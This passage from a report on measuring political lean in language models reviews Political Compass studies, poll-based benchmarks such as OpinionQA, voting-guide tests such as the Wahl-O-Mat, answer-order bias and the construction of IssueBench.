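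Röttger's team, some of whom later worked on IssueBench, studied how much the result depends on how researchers give the test. They found 12 works up to February 2024 that had used the test on a language model, and ten of these pressed the model to pick one of the four answers. Only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. All 12 covered some version of GPT-3.5, and most placed it in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, but its economic score in English ranged from about 0 to -7. A team that translated the test into Bangla got roughly (2, 3), which is right-wing and authoritarian. The studies used different model versions as well as different methods, so prompt wording can't explain all of the spread.

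In their first experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options, without requiring them to choose one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 76% of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers then read, 63 argued for both sides, which the test doesn't allow. Another 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer.

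The researchers then increased the pressure in four steps. The strongest prompt warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. GPT-4 still rarely gave a valid answer. GPT-3.5 chose an option at least 81% of the time, while the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned such consequences. A published coordinate may therefore describe how a model answers under pressure that ordinary users seldom apply.

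For the next experiment they kept the propositions and options the same and changed only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". They tried ten versions on the two models that had given the most valid answers:

| Model | One wording (economic, social) | Another wording (economic, social) | Propositions on which the model contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|
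| Mistral 7B | (-3.6, -5.2) | (-6.0, -3.5) | 14 of 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | (-1.5, -1.9) | (-3.2, -4.4) | 23 of 62 |

Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant throughout, but each moved by about three points, more than the distance between Biden and Trump on the site's 2020 chart.

In the last experiment, the same two models had to take a clear stance in free-form writing, such as a blog post or a podcast. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing or disagreeing, and matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in its own writing on 19 propositions. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition.

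Most of these changes moved the models to the right on economics and toward the libertarian end of the social axis. A general increase in disagreement could produce much the same result, so the shift does not necessarily mean that free writing reveals a different ideology. Agreement is the authoritarian answer on most of the social items, so disagreeing more often makes a model look more libertarian. On economics, a left-leaning model mainly agrees with left-wing statements, so switching to disagreement usually counts as a move to the right.

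Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should test models in the settings they care about, check several wordings, and limit their claims to the settings they tested. Their advice still holds, but the models they studied are now old, and the effects may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

### Later stability tests

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later tried to separate the causes of the instability in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They gave the test to four small open models with the same ten opening questions, then used analysis of variance, which divides the spread in scores among possible causes. Technical settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference. The opening question significantly changed the economic score and affected the social score less consistently.

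They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them a little further on new text, using one political and one neutral dataset for each of four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. Neutral text significantly shifted the social score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and political text did so in 13. Each kind of text significantly shifted the economic score in 11 of 16. The researchers found the same general pattern on 8 Values, a similar quiz with four axes. If the test measured something like political opinion, one would expect the political text to matter more. The counts don't show how large each shift was, so political text may still have had a bigger effect. Even so, a company that sees its model's score change after an update can't assume that political material in the training data caused the change.

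*Navigating the digital spectrum*, a September 2026 study, tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. It also varied the instructions, the labels and order of the answers, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The study sampled 300 combinations for each model at each of three levels of precision. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while quantization had the smallest effect. The larger models still leaned libertarian-left on average. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study that reworded each proposition in 11 ways, also found that larger models scored further in that direction.

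Some prompt wordings had large effects on single items. When the 2026 team told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", average agreement with the racial superiority proposition rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. A tester who added a line like this to stop models from dodging questions would also change their answers.

The same study shows why a score near zero is a poor sign of moderation. The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre because its answers were no more consistent than random ones. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to act as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-wing answers fell only from 71% to 64%. It kept most of its positions but expressed them more mildly, which is enough to move a score toward zero.

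### Agreement among quizzes

Researchers can use many quizzes to offset the faults of any single one. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests in 2023, and 14 placed it on the left. In 2024 he extended the work to 24 chat models and found most were left of centre on both economic and social questions. He varied the wording around each question and asked up to ten times for a valid answer. If none came, he picked one at random. Random answers would normally pull a score toward the centre, so they are unlikely to have created the lean.

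Rozado's results make it hard to blame the leftward finding on one quiz's scoring. But they aren't 15 independent confirmations, because such quizzes return to the same topics and mostly use the same format. If a model tends to agree with statements about helping the poor, every quiz with such a statement will record it. Statisticians have a formula for this problem. If the errors of any two quizzes have a correlation of r, then n quizzes are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

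n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

If the quizzes had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, to take an illustrative figure, Rozado's 15 quizzes would give about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more quizzes also can't show how models answer a different kind of question, such as the real referendums on which Barmettler's models moved toward the centre.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test, 8 Values and the 46-item SapplyValues to measure how closely the quizzes' results match. The economic scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, so the three quizzes ranked the models in much the same order from left to right. A model could still fall on different sides of the centre depending on the quiz. Grok 4, for example, scored slightly left on the Political Compass and slightly right on the other two.

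The social scores were less consistent. The Political Compass social axis had almost no correlation with the authority axis of SapplyValues (0.03), but a strong one with its axis for progressive cultural views (0.72). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for AI models, the Political Compass axis measures cultural progressivism more than attitudes to authority. That is consistent with its items about sex and religion, but they also found a correlation of 0.74 between this axis and the equivalent one in 8 Values. SapplyValues may therefore be the exception, but either way the meaning of "libertarian" depends on the quiz.

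### How stable the rankings are

The best evidence for the test comes from the same study. Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven newer models with the ten opening questions that Röttger's team had used. On most axes, differences between the models accounted for over 90% of the variance in scores, and the opening question for less than 2%. On the Political Compass economic axis, the figures were 97% and 0.5%. Each model's economic score had a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points across the ten opening questions.

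The published averages imply that differences between models would account for about 96% of the variance in economic scores even without Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored +3.0 while the other six models all scored on the left. This suggests that the test can reliably tell some models apart, at least when everything else stays fixed. Grok's score also shows that the test doesn't place every model on the left.

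The experiment was narrow, however, because the researchers changed only the opening question, always demanded one of the listed answers, and kept the propositions in English. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with other studies that found large effects from changing the language or letting models write freely. It is better evidence of how models compare under one procedure than of any model's exact position. Gemini 2.5 Flash (-6.3) was clearly to the left of Grok, but Llama 4 Maverick (-4.0) and a Qwen model (-4.1) were too close to rank.

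Bućan and colleagues gave seven models a 70-item quiz similar to 8 Values, with and without instructions to adopt one of 12 political personas, such as a hardline authoritarian. The instructions accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while differences between models accounted for less than 3%. This study and the previous one reached seemingly opposite results because they varied different things, so a percentage of variance is meaningful only alongside a list of what the researchers changed. The previous study's ten questions were nearly identical, so their wording could make little difference, whereas the 12 personas were chosen to span the political spectrum, which left little variance for other factors to explain.

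### Reading a compass score

The Political Compass works best for rough comparisons, such as checking whether two models differ greatly or whether an update has moved a model, provided that the language, set of wordings and answer format stay the same. Testers should use at least several wordings and both orders of the answer options, because a small shift in a single run can't be distinguished from noise. They should also report how often each model declined to choose and publish the answers to individual propositions, so that readers can see whether a libertarian score came from views on surveillance and drugs or from rejecting astrology.

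The exact coordinates deserve much less trust. Changing the language can shift a model's score by as much as a half-point gap between two models. Comparisons with politicians are even weaker, because the site places politicians using a different procedure from the one that produces a chatbot's forced answers. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the score may also reflect the model's guess about who is asking. Testers who want a position based on an explicit theory of left and right would do better with survey items built for that purpose, such as those Faulborn and colleagues used.

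A compass score is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and found no statistically significant relationship between the models' errors and their quiz scores. With only 26 models, they could easily have missed a modest relationship, and their reference ratings described whole news outlets, not individual articles. Even so, a compass score can't replace a direct test of whether a model labels news fairly.

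## Using questions from opinion polls and voting guides

Opinion polls and voting guides give testers information that the Political Compass Test lacks. Their makers explain how they write and choose the questions, people have answered the poll questions, and parties have taken official positions on the voting-guide statements. But the makers didn't write these questions to test AI, and their reasons for choosing them affect what a model's score means.

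### How pollsters choose questions

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how Pew, whose polls supply many of the items in American tests, chooses its questions. Staff pick topics by considering what is happening in the country and the world, and what will matter to the public, policymakers and the media. They also regularly repeat old questions to see whether opinion has changed, keeping the same wording and a similar place in the questionnaire because changing either could affect the answers. A Pew poll therefore mixes current topics with ones that seemed important when the older questions were first written.

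Pew's staff discuss several drafts and often try out new questions in focus groups, interviews or small online surveys. Sometimes they first ask a question without answer options, then turn the most common replies into options. Listing options can change the answers a lot. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of people chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it was on a list of five, but only 35% named it without a list. Pew publishes the exact wording and order of its questions, so a tester can at least see what people were responding to.

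Pollsters also have some reason to prefer questions that divide people, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way reveals little about how groups differ. But Pew's guide doesn't list this as a rule, and Pew's polls also cover subjects such as health and personal relationships. Researchers who reuse a poll to test AI models often select the divisive questions themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel, for example, picked the Pew questions that most divided the parties.

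### How voting-guide builders choose statements

A voting guide matches people with parties, so its builders check that the parties give different answers to its statements. StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions* describes how this was done for a European election version of the Dutch guide. The editors go through voter polls, party platforms and the news, and write 60 to 70 statements. Each party agrees, disagrees or stays neutral, and explains why. The editors check these answers against the platforms, then choose 30 statements, excluding those that too many parties agree on. They don't aim to put new issues on the agenda, so a topic that parties ignore may never appear.

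In Germany, young and first-time voters draft the statements for the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, with experts advising them. They start with 80 to 100 statements, according to *In use millions of times* by 3pc, the agency that designed the site. After the parties have answered, the drafters keep 38 statements that the parties disagree on and that cover the main election issues and a broad range of topics.

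The makers of De Stemtest, a Belgian guide, have published an unusually full account of their choices. Walgrave, Rihoux and Nuytemans (2024), in *De stellingselectie voor De Stemtest 2024*, describe roughly the following steps for a family of 12 related tests:

1. The team decided how many statements each policy area should get, with more for important areas such as education.
2. They collected nearly 1,000 candidate statements from the news, newsrooms, party programmes and 33 experts. They checked with ordinary citizens that the statements made sense, and cut the list to 348.
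3. The parties answered. Academics on the team had predicted the answers, and when a party surprised them they looked for written evidence of its position. If they found none, they asked the party to change its answer.
4. They dropped 62 statements, or 18%, because the parties didn't differ on them.
5. They put 235 statements from the larger tests to samples of about 900 people each, and also asked how those people planned to vote.
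6. Software searched for the best combination of 25 or 35 statements for each test.

The software had to balance the wording, and in the final tests 39% of statements had a left-wing formulation, 38% a right-wing one and 23% neither. It also had to keep the number of statements on each topic between a minimum and a maximum. The last criterion was to place as many voters as possible close to the party they intended to vote for. The team therefore chose the final list partly for how well it sorted Belgian voters in early 2024, and it may not sort AI models as well.

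Parties cannot veto a statement under the Dutch or Belgian rules, but they can affect the list through their answers, because a statement on which they all agree is likely to be dropped. Walgrave and colleagues report that in 2024 parties increasingly gave the answers they thought most voters wanted, and that the number of statements on which all parties agreed rose fairly sharply compared with 2019. A party that hides an unpopular position this way may help remove the statement about it.

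### What the selection does to the list

Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave, in *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, examined 954 statements from 26 guides published in nine countries between 2002 and 2012. They found that 93% separated at least one party from the others. Such statements suit a voting guide, but they make politics look more divided than it is.

Removing the statements on which all parties agree widens the gap between a model's agreement with one party and its agreement with another. Suppose a model sides with one party on 60% of the 286 statements that remained in the Belgian pool, and with that party's opponent on the other 40%. The gap is 20 percentage points. If the tester puts back the 62 statements on which all parties agreed, and the model gives the shared answer to each, it agrees with the first party on 67% of all 348 statements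 and with the second on 51%, a gap of about 16 points. The disputed statements are better for telling the two sides apart, but a tester who uses only those should not describe the result as the model's agreement with each party on politics in general.

The topics in voting guides don't closely follow public debate. Van Camp and colleagues compared guides with party manifestos from the same elections and found no significant correlation between the attention each gave to 13 issues. The economy took up 23% of the manifestos but only 4% of the guides' statements. The researchers attribute this to the builders' wish to cover many issues, which leaves less space for the biggest one. The gap is also partly due to the categories used, because taxes, work and social security were counted separately from the economy. Together, the four made up 46% of the manifestos and 37% of the statements.

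The mix of topics also varies by country. Statements about the economic divide between left and right made up 12% of the Finnish guides but 40% of Vote Compass, which covered Canada and the United States. A model that is left-wing on economics and moderate on everything else would probably look further left on Vote Compass than on the Finnish guides.

Lists go out of date as well. In the years that Van Camp's team studied, only 3% of StemWijzer's statements were about housing. By October 2025, housing was one of the guide's key issues, along with migration and welfare spending, according to Dutch News' *Stemwijzer launched to guide voters through electoral jungle* (2025). A tester who reused the 2012 list would barely touch on one of the main subjects of Dutch politics in 2025.

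Political scientists help to build most of the guides, but the statements aren't always well written. About 17% of the 954 statements covered two things at once, or combined a policy with an argument for it. Also, 19% proposed more or less of something, such as heavier punishments, which makes disagreement ambiguous. A person who disagrees might be happy with current punishments or think them too harsh.

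### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, one of the first large tests made from poll questions. Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions come from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of people whom Pew surveys repeatedly, and cover topics from guns to personal relationships. OpinionQA also includes the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65.

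They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Instead of asking for one answer, they recorded the probability that each model gave to every option. They then measured how closely these probabilities matched the way people had answered:

A = average over all questions of [1 - W / (N - 1)]

N is the number of answer options, not counting refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement, in steps along the answer scale, needed to turn one set of answers into the other. A is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible one. Santurkar and colleagues call A "representativeness" when they compare a model with the public or a group.

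Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the public splits evenly between the first two. If a model always picks the first, half the public's answers would have to move one step to match it, so W is 0.5 and A is 1 - 0.5/3, or 0.83. If the model always picks the last, half the answers would have to move three steps and half two, so W is 2.5 and A is 0.17. A measure that counted only exact matches would not show how far the model's answers were from the public's.

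None of the models represented the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The scores for four of the OpenAI models show how the match with different groups changed:

| Model | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
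|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

The first two are base models, which have only learned to continue text from the internet. They were closest to moderates and to people on low incomes. OpenAI had trained the other two further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Those models were closest to liberals, and also to wealthy and well-educated people, but on religion both were closer to conservatives.

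The table also shows that text-davinci-003 matched every group worse than ada did, including liberals. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while real groups are divided. For example, it put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden, which is far more uniform than actual Democrats. The measure therefore reflects both which side a model takes and how firmly it takes it. A tester who wants to measure only which side a model takes should compare scores within a row, not between rows.

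### Answer order and random answers

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offer an explanation for why ada, one of the smallest models, matched Americans best. They argue that the order and labels of the options largely determine how models answer surveys, and that the answers are close to random after correcting for this. If they are right, this would undermine much of the research in this area.

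They gave 43 models, up to GPT-4 and Llama 3, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. They tried many orders of the options for each question, and measured how far the share of answers labelled "A" differed from what an unbiased model would give:

A-bias = P(A) - 1/k

P(A) is the probability of choosing the label "A", averaged over the different orders, and k is the number of options. All the models had a substantial bias of this kind, and small ones sometimes chose "A" almost every time. When the researchers averaged the answers over all the orders, the base models were about equally likely to choose each option. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched the census best, was closer to it than to uniform on only six of the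 25 questions.

A model that answers at random will still appear to represent the group whose answers are most evenly spread. On a four-option question, such a model gives each option 25%. Under the OpinionQA measure, it gets a perfect 1 against a group that is evenly spread over the four options, but only 0.5 against a group that unanimously picks the first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated their analysis on the Pew questions and on international surveys. Moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and the base models in OpinionQA had seemed to represent these same groups.

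The census questions are an odd choice for studying opinions, since a model has no sex or health insurance and has little reason to prefer one answer. But the test gave similar results on opinion questions, so the objection is hard to dismiss for base models. It is less convincing for the liberal lean of the later OpenAI models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this lean could also be an artefact of answer order, but Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they rearranged the options.

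More recent evidence suggests that the problem is now much smaller in many models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models change their answers under pressure, found in its initial screening that being listed first made an option only about 2 percentage points more likely to be chosen. In 83% of model-question combinations, the model gave the same answer in all 33 runs, even though the options were reversed in 12 of them. Changing which letter stood for which answer had no effect. GPT-5 mini was an exception, favouring the last option by 23 points in one yes-or-no format. When *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed the answer options in its own experiment, its main measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584.

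Small open models are still sensitive to the order of answer options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found substantial order effects in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For Mistral 7B, the order alone changed one measure of bias fourfold. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average survey answer of a model with about 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals about 0.4 on this report's S scale, which runs from -1 to 1, and is enough to turn a mild left lean into a mild right one if most items have the same direction.

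Current models can also strongly prefer a particular answer regardless of order. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some favoured "yes" and others "no" on logic questions. These newer studies used different tasks and measures from the 2023 experiment, so they can't show exactly how much has changed. Still, the claim that models' answers are little more than order effects and noise doesn't fit the current evidence on large models. The order of the options also can't explain Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models' poll answers moved sharply toward Republicans when the asker claimed to be one.

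A tester can remove most of the remaining bias from the order of the options by asking every question in both orders, averaging the results and reporting the difference. Pew does something similar in its surveys of people, reading the options for one of its abortion questions in reverse order to half the sample. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy when a model is accessible only through a company's servers. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias.

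### World Values Survey items instead of the Political Compass

Faulborn and colleagues used survey questions to check whether the Political Compass exaggerates models' lean. They gave each model both the test's 62 propositions and 27 statements from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, two long-running academic surveys of social attitudes. They used the same prompts and scoring for both lists, so their study isolates the effect of the questions better than most comparisons of tests.

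The researchers started from a political science definition of ideology as a set of connected and fairly stable ideas. By this definition, a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no lean on it. They had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement, then combined all three versions with ten prompt openings. They scored economic and cultural items separately because research on the American public suggests that a single left-right line describes people's views poorly. Three runs of each prompt on 11 models produced 88,110 answers. Most were free text, which a trained classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement, neutrality or irrelevance. The researchers discarded about a third of the data because the classifier wasn't confident enough.

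The World Values Survey items produced a smaller lean than the Political Compass for only some models. The Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall left lean and the cultural lean of three open models, but GPT-4 was near the centre on both lists. No model was clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions were generally further left than their base versions.

The lists also ranked the models somewhat differently. Faulborn and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.71 between the two economic rankings and 0.6 between the two cultural ones. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so the two lists put the same model further left in roughly 47 pairs on economics and 44 on culture.

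All of these models date from early 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use today. Because the two lists differ in both wording and topic, the study can't separate the effect of one from that of the other. The study also used statements from the World Values Survey without the survey's answer scale. One survey question has people place themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone and the view that people should take more responsibility for themselves. A model that agrees with the first view when shown it alone may not reject the second.

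The team didn't use the public's answers as the reference point either, so their scores don't show whether a model is to the left of any real public. A tester who kept the survey's original format could check this by comparing the model's answers with the survey's published results.

### The Wahl-O-Mat and the 2025 German election

With a voting guide, the tester can compare a model with political parties instead. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe gave three models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat voting guide for the 2025 German federal election, which covered subjects such as energy, migration and military aid to Ukraine. They asked each model to agree, disagree or stay neutral, in German and in English, and repeated every question 100 times. They measured a model's agreement with a party as the share of statements on which both gave the same answer.

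The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's chat model and Grok 3 mini. The results for the first two were as follows:

| Party | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 58% | 66% | 37% | 61% |
| Greens | 58% | 84% | 39% | 63% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 55% | 76% | 42% | 71% |
| FDP (market liberal) | 34% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
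| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26% | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| AfD (right-wing populist) | 11% | 26% | 11% | 26% |

Grok also agreed most with the Greens (66%) and the SPD (63%) in English, and least with the AfD (11%), even though its developer had said it wanted to build a less "woke" model. A model choosing at random among the three answers would match any party about a third of the time, so matching the AfD on only four of 38 statements is unlikely to be due to chance.

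Kurtulus and Kruspe describe the left lean as largely independent of language. The order of the parties was broadly the same in English and German, but the percentages changed a great deal. Agreement was higher in German for every party, including those on the right, so the models can't simply have moved left. A likely reason is that they gave more neutral answers in English. A neutral answer counts as a mismatch with every party that took a side, so it lowers agreement with both left and right. In English, DeepSeek matched the SPD on 16 statements and the AfD on four, which leaves at least 18 on which it matched neither. Kurtulus and Kruspe also cite an earlier Wahl-O-Mat study by Rettenberger and colleagues, who found that German prompts drew clearer positions than English ones. Testers should report the number of neutral answers beside the party scores, because a model that gives many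 of them can appear to favor no party.

Rettenberger's team tested open models with the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election and found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. *Large Means Left* (2025) found the same pattern with the same guide. These results from outside the United States support the usual finding that models lean left, and they rely on questions that people with no interest in AI had chosen. But Kurtulus and Kruspe's study, published in December 2025, tested GPT-3.5, which was already several generations old, so it is better evidence about the method than about current chatbots.

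Agreement with parties also differs from agreement with voters, because a guide weights each party's answers equally, however many people voted for it. In 2025, the SPD and the Greens together won about 28% of the vote, roughly as much as the CDU/CSU alone, and the AfD came second with about 21%. To find out whether a model is left of the German public, a tester would need to know how the public answers the same 38 statements.

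A model can match a party closely without supporting it. In Belgium, Walgrave and colleagues searched millions of combinations of statements, and with every one of them most voters were closest to a party other than the one they planned to vote for. People choose parties for many reasons besides their policies. The choice of statements also matters. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) found in a simulation that it considerably affects which party a guide recommends. GPT-3.5's 84% match with the Greens means that it gave the same answer as the party on 32 of 38 statements, and a different 38 might have put another party first.

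## Drawing topics from what people ask chatbots

Pollsters, parties and editors chose the questions in the tests described so far, and few of them had chatbots in mind. A tester can instead take topics from records of what people type into chatbots. This makes most sense when the tester is worried about influence on users, since a slanted answer affects only the people who receive it. IssueBench, the collection of writing requests introduced earlier, is the best-documented test of this kind. Röttger and colleagues, who created it, describe each step they took to reduce 1.77 million prompts to 212 issues.

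### From prompts to issues

They started with the first message of each conversation in five datasets. The largest, LMSYS-1M, comes from a website where people compare models. WildChat comes from a site that offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ShareGPT from people who saved their chats with a browser plugin. Anthropic collected the fourth to train more helpful models, and academics collected the fifth, PRISM, to study how people want models to behave.

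| Step | What remained | Who or what decided | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting first prompts | 1,773,968 prompts | Users of five platforms and projects | Everyone else, and later messages |
| Rough filtering | 408,410 prompts | Language software and keyword rules | Other languages, programming, very short or long prompts |
| Finding political prompts | 32,134 prompts | GPT-4 | Whatever it did not consider political |
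| Grouping by topic | 19,661 prompts in 396 clusters | A clustering program | Rare topics |
| Reviewing the clusters | 212 issues | The researchers | Spam, very toxic prompts, formats and forecasts |

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) studied 4.3 million conversations from LMSYS-1M, WildChat and ShareChat, which contains chats that users made public. Politics came up in 3.3% of WildChat conversations, 3.9% of those from LMSYS-1M and 18.7% of those in ShareChat. LMSYS-1M and WildChat supplied 81% of the political prompts, and neither represents the general public. A tester who draws topics from what people ask chatbots is therefore also choosing which users' questions to include.

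Keeping only the first message of each conversation also misses political content, because politics often comes up later. Zu found politics in 2.6% of WildChat conversations with one user message and in 12.4% of those with 11 or more.

Researchers must also choose a definition of "political". Röttger and colleagues included any matter of public concern that is or has been the subject of public debate or collective decisions. Two people applied this definition to 1,000 random prompts and labelled 75 as political and 80 as borderline. GPT-4, whose instructions also mentioned "any value-laden or controversial topic", matched the final labels 94.7% of the time. But it kept only 7.9% of the full set, compared with the 15.5% of the sample that people had labelled political or borderline, which suggests that it dropped many borderline prompts.

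Zu defined politics as anything that involves public power or governing, including requests for help with official forms. By that definition, government services made up 18.7% of political conversations in WildChat, the same share as policy and legislation. A test using this definition would probably have more items about dealing with the state.

The clustering program grouped prompts with similar meanings and required at least 15 prompts per cluster. About 39% of the political prompts did not fit into any cluster. The researchers then removed 94 clusters of spam, 39 of very toxic prompts, 44 whose prompts shared only a format, such as grammar correction, and six that asked for forecasts, such as who would win the next British election. These figures leave 213 clusters, not 212, so one of the published counts must be slightly off. Without the toxic clusters, IssueBench is poorly suited to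 detecting whether a model treats abuse of one group differently from abuse of another.

IssueBench takes its topics from users' prompts, but the researchers worded the issues themselves, writing "the legalization of marijuana", for example, rather than just "marijuana". They gave every issue equal weight, although the clusters ranged from 15 prompts to 540. How often users ask about a topic therefore determines whether it gets into IssueBench, but not how much it counts. Corruption counts twice because "political corruption" and "government corruption" are separate issues.

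### Turning requests into templates

GPT-4 identified about 8,700 of the political prompts as requests for writing help. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the topic with a blank. They kept spelling mistakes but removed any slant, so a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. More than half of the templates needed changes beyond replacing the topic.

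After removing duplicates, the team had 3,916 templates. They combined each one with each issue in three framings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad":

212 issues x 3,916 templates x 3 framings = 2,490,576 prompts

They used only 1,000 of the templates and found that 250 would have given almost the same results for each issue. A tester with a limited budget should therefore add issues rather than templates.

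IssueBench covers only requests for writing help, which are not the most common political use of chatbots. In Zu's data, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or explanation, and only 13% asked for help with writing or drafting.

### What the models wrote

Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024 and added DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini in July 2025, so their results cover models that are now old. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each text into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal. If at least half of a model's texts on an issue fell into one category, the researchers counted this as a majority stance.

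With the neutral framing, every model had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues. Neutrality counts as a stance here, so the models did not necessarily take sides on that many. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 issues, of which 67 were in favour, 44 against and 69 neutral.

Of the 212 issues, 25 are about crime or hateful ideology, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, where one-sidedness is welcome. Even if GPT-4o-mini's answers were one-sided on all 25, they were also one-sided on 86 of the other 187. Its answers were neutral on the ethics of abortion, but consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. They also favoured helping the homeless, but this is weaker evidence of partisan lean because people disagree mostly about how to help.

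The models had very similar profiles. The researchers compared them using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = (D(P, M) + D(Q, M)) / 2, where D(P, M) = sum of p_k log2(p_k / m_k)

P and Q are the shares of two models' texts in each category k, and M is the average of P and Q. JSD is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Averaged over all issues, it was below 0.03 for every pair of models. A difference this small can still matter on a single issue. For example, two models have a JSD of 0.03 if one writes in favour 60% of the time and neutrally 40% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The models differed most on Chinese politics, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek usually wrote positively about China's political system and the others were more negative.

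Most models followed explicit instructions to take a side. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 of the positively framed issues and against on 197 of the negatively framed ones. However, across all the models, the more favourable they were by default, the less often they wrote a wholly negative text when asked.

### The 20 issues behind the partisan result

To test whether these stances amount to a partisan lean, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where millions of volunteers answer political questions. Only 20 of the 212 issues matched a question on the site.

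Voters and the models' texts were both scored on each of the 20 issues by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour, giving a number from -1 to 1. The average gap between the models and Democratic voters was 0.27, compared with 0.77 for Republican voters. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, and on eight they were further out than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty (-0.04), while the models mostly wrote against it (about -0.5).

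If each issue were a coin toss, a split as uneven as 17 to 3 would happen about once in 400 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The bigger problem is how the issues were selected. The researchers caution that the 20 issues are not necessarily representative of American politics, and that iSideWith's volunteers may not represent American voters. The comparison could include only issues that also appeared on a political questionnaire, so IssueBench's best-known partisan finding depends much less on what users ask about than the rest of the test does.

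The scale also gives neutral texts the same score as an even split between opposing views. Voters on iSideWith had to answer yes or no, but a model can write a neutral text. A model that wrote only balanced essays about the death penalty would score 0, almost exactly matching the Democrats, who were divided on the issue.

### The Swedish election study

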